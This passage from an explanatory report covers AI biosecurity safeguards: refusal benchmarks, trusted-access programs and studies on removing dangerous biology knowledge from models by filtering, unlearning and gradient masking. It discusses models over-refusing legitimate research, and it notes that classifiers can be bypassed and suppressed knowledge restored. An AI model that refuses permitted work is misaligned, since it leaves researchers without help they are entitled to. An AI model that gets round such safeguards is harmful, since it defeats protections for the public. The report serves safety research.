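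J gives the two kinds of error equal weight, which is a weakness in a measure of safety. Model A misses 10 risky questions and model B misses 40. If one of B's 30 extra answers could contribute to a pandemic, a developer might reasonably prefer A despite its score. Anderljung and Hazell's ratios account for this by including the size of the harm.

The score also depends on who decides what counts as risky. Refusing to design a protein that attaches to a bacterial toxin improves a model's J in RefusalBench, while BioSecBench-Refusal counts refusing to design one that attaches to a cobra toxin as blocking legitimate research. The bacterial toxin is on an official list of dangerous agents, which is a reason for more care, but a protein that attaches to either toxin is a natural starting point for an antidote.

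Researchers behind both tests have a commercial interest in looser filters. BioSecBench-Refusal has several authors who work for LatchBio or American Wetware, companies involved in AI tools for biology, and the test ran on LatchBio's platform. RefusalBench has five authors, all from Applied Scientific Intelligence, and mentions that they had run into inconsistent refusals in their own work. However, both teams published their methods, and the wide range of refusal rates in both tests is hard to attribute to bias. The newest Claude model in either test was Opus 4.8, so the results predate Fable 5 and its broader filter.

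### Trusted access

To serve professionals, developers are relying more on trusted access than on better filters. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations its most capable models, including Mythos, with looser biology safeguards for their own research and development. Other safeguards, including those against hacking, stay on. A separate Cyber Verification Program loosens the hacking safeguards for approved security teams.

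Anthropic set up the biology scheme with the US government and announced on 27 August 2026 that it had enrolled the first participants. It does not appear to have published the number. In the same announcement, it offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, but biologists and chemists who accepted one would still be limited to Opus models. More information is available on security, where Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries.

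When Anthropic invited applications for grants to study rare diseases, it said that projects likely to run into the biology filter "may be eligible for exemptions". Applicants could not tell from this what would qualify.

OpenAI runs similar schemes. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI admits that its ordinary safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing useful work. To use its models for biology research, applicants must prove their identity, their membership of an organisation, and their authority to apply on its behalf. The research must also fit the organisation's mission, and OpenAI may ask for further documents.

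These conditions use membership of an established institution as a proxy for good intentions. This is reasonable, because a university or drug company has biosafety staff, a reputation to protect and some knowledge of what its employees are doing. But it excludes self-employed scientists and admits malicious employees of respectable laboratories. Access has also depended on location. When Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic offered it only to a set of American organisations, though it said it was working with the government to admit more partners in the United States and abroad.

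Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, have proposed a clearer division. Their test, BioTIER, sorts 542 questions into three groups according to who should get an answer.

| Group | Questions | Example of the subject matter | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Obtaining live high-risk pathogens | Nobody, except specially vetted biosecurity researchers |
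| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | General methods of engineering viruses | Verified scientists |
| Related biology | 144 | Harmless topics, and basic or widely known facts about risky ones | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues argue that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge belongs in the most dangerous group, even though almost half of their questions fall into it. At launch, Fable 5 withheld answers to questions in all three groups. Since August, its filter has come much closer to what they propose for the general public, but the middle group works as intended only if verified scientists can get access to those answers. Their proposal would also leave an independent virologist without that access, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules do, unless someone finds a way to verify individuals as well as institutions.

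## Removing a capability from an AI model during or after training

A safety classifier leaves the model itself unchanged, so anyone who gets past the classifier can access all of the model's knowledge. Developers who publish a model's weights can't rely on classifiers, because users can run the model without them. Several research groups have therefore tried to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself. Removing it would also avoid false positives, if it removed nothing else.

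Researchers divide what a model might learn into *forget* knowledge, which they want to remove, and *retain* knowledge, which they want to keep. *Adjacent* knowledge is the retain knowledge closest to the target. If the target is virology, immunology is adjacent and French history is not. Removing the target is most likely to damage adjacent knowledge, and an average over everything the model knows can easily hide that damage.

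### Three methods

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large amount of text. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. Researchers can intervene before, during or after this process.

*Data filtering* happens before training. Developers scan the text with a program that needs little compute, delete the documents it flags, and train the model on the rest.

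In *unlearning*, developers train a finished model further so that it gets worse at predicting text related to the capability they want to remove but stays good at predicting other text. This takes much less computing than training a new model, but it often suppresses knowledge without erasing it, and more training can bring it back.

*Selective gradient masking* confines a subject to a part of the network that developers can delete:

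1. Developers set aside a small part of the network before training.
2. When the model reads forget text, the training program adjusts only that part.
3. On some of the other text, the program switches that part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. After training, developers set the weights in that part to zero.

### What a keyword filter deletes

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep a model from learning biology relevant to weapons. They trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The topics they tried to exclude were fairly harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge, such as methods of engineering viruses and the history of bioterrorism.

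They used another AI model to compile a list of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 research papers on these topics. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of the terms. In the strictest version, they deleted every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training text. In a less strict version, they kept the flagged documents that a small classifier labeled harmless.

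| Filter | Score on hazardous topics | Score on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

A model that guessed would score about 25% on the hazardous topics, so the keyword filter removed about two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. The general scores hardly changed, and the small rise in the last row comes mostly from one reading test and probably means little. But three of the four general tests measure reading comprehension or common sense, so losing knowledge of medicine or immunology would barely affect their scores. On the fourth, which covers 57 school and university subjects, the score fell by 1.7 points with keywords alone and by 1.0 with the classifier added.

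The filter deleted much more than its target. On a set of test documents, the keyword list flagged 98% of the hazardous ones (its *recall*), but 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its *precision*). The list included "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", so the filter would have deleted a leaflet for expectant parents that mentioned both.

The harmless share of the documents flagged by the keyword list was probably even higher in the real training text, because about 36% of the test documents were hazardous and the share on the web is surely far lower. When O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier to delete only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not, it deleted 0.94% of the main training text. If about that much of the text was hazardous, only 11 of every 100 documents deleted by the keyword list were hazardous. The list would then have deleted some 31 million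 harmless documents from a total of about 410 million. The main experiments did not include a model trained with the narrower filter, so it's unclear whether that filter would have kept out as much hazardous knowledge.

Filtering deleted 31 million harmless documents from the training data, but it caused little measured loss in abilities it wasn't meant to affect. A model can usually learn the same facts from other documents, and the filtered models were trained on slightly more of the remaining text to make up the difference.

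The filtered models could still answer hazardous questions when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a research abstract containing the answer. This is a serious gap if the model can search the web. But a developer could also use this ability to offer trusted access, by connecting the model to a library of the deleted material only for vetted users.

### Deleting words instead of documents

A document filter may discard a nurse's whole biography because of two paragraphs about drug doses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested filtering only the words about the unwanted subject, either by hiding them from the model or by letting the model read them without learning to predict them. The aim was to remove knowledge of medicine while preserving knowledge of biology, an adjacent subject.

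They trained models with 521 million parameters on text from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of the words. For any given loss of medical knowledge, filtering words removed less knowledge of biology than filtering documents did. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering words also removed far more medical knowledge. The largest models trained on word-filtered text predicted medical text only about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

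The largest filtered models did little better than guessing on medical exam questions, but their scores in biology, other sciences and the humanities did not drop noticeably. This is good evidence that a developer can remove one subject and keep a closely related one, at least when the two have fairly distinct vocabularies. A dangerous technique within virology might be harder to mark word by word, because legitimate research in the field uses the same terms.

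### A removable part of the network

Both kinds of filter depend on labels, and some of the text a model is meant to forget always gets past them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed selective gradient masking partly to address this problem. In one test, they trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, while leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part of the model, what remained was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The removable part had already specialised in Spanish, so it absorbed most of the unlabelled text too.

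Their more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The subject to be removed was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which deleted only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

They reported the damage as a *compute penalty*. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same standard with 38% less computing.

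| Method | Biology (forget) | Medicine, chemistry and environment (adjacent) | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

The negative figures arise because every model had the same computing budget, so a model trained without biology text was trained on more history text instead.

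Shilov and colleagues describe the drawback of gradient masking as a 6% slowdown on general knowledge. For someone worried about spillover, the 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment matters more. Medical articles contain a lot of biology, and the removable part of the model probably absorbed some of it, just as it absorbed the unlabelled Spanish. This absorption makes the method robust to bad labels, but it may also weaken the model more in neighbouring subjects.

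Shilov and colleagues argue that gradient masking still offers the best trade-off. When they compared models at points in training where each had equal knowledge of the adjacent subjects, the masked model had the least knowledge of biology. They found the same pattern with military topics. Their argument is fair if a developer can pay for the extra training the masked model needs to catch up. On a fixed budget, though, the weak filter preserved far more knowledge of medicine and removed nearly as much knowledge of biology. The choice between the two methods depends on how dangerous the last few per cent of biology knowledge is.

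Gradient masking can also produce two models from one training run, a full version for vetted users and a reduced version for everyone else. In the main Wikipedia experiment, however, the full version was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85% even before deletion, so a vetted biologist would have gained little from it. Looser masking cut the penalty before deletion to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was still 88%.

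*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* extends this idea to a model with several removable modules. The researchers used one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. A developer could switch on virology for a vaccine laboratory and leave cybersecurity off. With four modules, one training run produces 16 possible combinations, whereas filtering would require a separate model for each.

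In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the results closely matched those of separately filtered models, with only small losses on the core text that every version keeps. But the measure of core knowledge is a single average across educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers, so a loss confined to immunology would barely change it.

### Why adjacent subjects suffer most

Articles about antibiotics and bacteria share many words and ideas, and a model relies on much of the same internal structure to predict both. Researchers call this sharing *entanglement*. If a developer changes the weights to make the model worse at predicting text about bacteria, it is likely to get worse at predicting text about antibiotics too. Its predictions about French history are less likely to get worse, because that subject shares much less with bacteria.

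Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt tested this explanation in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026). They trained six models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using gradient masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They used the masking only to vary how separate biology was from other subjects, and did not delete the biology part afterwards.

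They then applied three unlearning methods to each model and compared the damage to retain knowledge at the same level of forgetting.

| Unlearning method | How it works | Reduction in damage in the most separated models |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Worsens predictions of biology text while training on other text | About 4 times |
| Representation misdirection | Scrambles the network's internal signals on biology text and holds them steady on other text | About 4 times |
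| Weight divergence regularisation | Trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their starting values | About 1.3 times |

The smallest effect is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. The other two are large enough to suggest that entanglement causes some of the damage. Wybitul and colleagues accept that masking may have changed other features too, so they can't attribute the whole difference to entanglement.

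Unlearning biology harmm​ed performance in medicine, chemistry and the environment more than in unrelated subjects. These three subjects were the closest to biology, and the unlearning methods did not protect them because they trained the model only on biology and unrelated text. Greater separation again reduced the damage by a factor of about four under weighted gradient ascent. The pattern was similar but uncertain with weight divergence, and there was no clear pattern with misdirection. A developer could presumably reduce the damage by adding text on neighbouring subjects, such as medical articles, to the text it protects, but this would help only the subjects it thinks to include.

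The choice of method mattered even more than separation did. Misdirection did roughly a hundredth as much damage as weight divergence to the knowledge the model was meant to keep. But its effects tend to be shallow. In the experiments by Shilov and colleagues, biology knowledge suppressed by misdirection came back much more easily than biology knowledge removed by filtering or masking.

### Viral proteins

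Protein language models are trained to fill in gaps in sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations, and developers usually publish the weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

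They checked the models' predictions about mutations against laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter but only by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. The filter separated the two abilities unusually cleanly, probably because a model learns little about the rest of biology from viral proteins. Medicine articles, by contrast, help a model learn biology, and vice versa.

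The filter was much less precise within virology. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the largest model's lost ability to predict viral sequences. Mutation predictions hardly changed for the family that includes influenza, even though the filter had removed those proteins too. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that retroviruses accounted for the most loss because the unfiltered model was best at predicting them. Such a filter would be badly under-inclusive as a safeguard against pandemics, and much of the burden would fall on scientists working on HIV. Anyone with the missing sequences could also restore the lost ability cheaply.

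### Unlearning dual-use knowledge

Most of these experiments remove a whole subject. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried the harder task of separating harmful from harmless requests within a single subject. He used pairs of questions that share a vocabulary, such as one about checking a software repair and one about exploiting the flaw. His method records the internal signals that the harmless questions produce in a model, then allows only weight changes that leave most of those signals intact.

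After this treatment, four models with 3 or 4 billion parameters still answered at least 99.6% of the harmless questions. That figure counts every question a model didn't refuse, even if its answer was wrong. Multiple-choice tests are a better measure of how much knowledge the models retained.

| Model | Hazardous hacking questions, before and after | General knowledge, before and after |
|---|---|---|
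| Gemma | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Qwen | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| SmolLM | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Granite was the only model that lost much hazardous knowledge, and it lost twice as many points on general knowledge. The other three kept nearly all of both. Ronchetti concludes that his method mostly made models refuse harmful requests and did not erase the facts. Qwen, for example, went from answering 22.5% of the harmful questions to 3.9%. Such refusals may be useful, but they are closer to what a classifier does than to removing a capability. He did not compare his method with other well-known unlearning methods, which might do better or worse.

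### From whole subjects to dangerous skills

These experiments used small models. The Wikipedia models had 254 million parameters, and the largest in the filtering and unlearning studies had 6.9 billion. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using a related technique on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but to remove unwanted behaviour learned in later training rather than a subject learned at the start.

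Encouragingly, Rathi and Radford, the study of removable modules, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering set larger models back further on the subject being removed, while performance on the retained subjects changed little. It is unknown whether this trend continues up to the most capable models. Several leading developers have said they filter harmful content from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the effects.

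Spanish, medicine and biology are also imperfect stand-ins for dangerous skills. A real target would be much smaller than a whole subject, so removing it might do less damage to the model's other abilities. But developers would have to separate harmful from harmless knowledge within a single subject, where the two are most closely connected. Ronchetti's results suggest that this could be much harder than removing biology from a model while keeping history.

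There is little evidence about removing skills that depend on general reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as producing abusive text. Finding flaws in software seems to depend less on particular facts than on reading code carefully, which a model can learn from almost any code. Anthropic's models also became skilled at predicting changes to a virus's shell without specific training, so deleting papers on the subject might not have prevented it. If a dangerous ability comes from general skill, a developer may be able to remove it only by making the model worse at much legitimate work.

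Mistakes in filtering training data are also slow to correct. A developer that deletes too much text may have to train a new model to restore what was lost, and might not notice the loss until a specialist complains. Anthropic, by contrast, could replace its biology filter without changing the model. Removable modules would make correction easier, because the developer could switch the knowledge back on.
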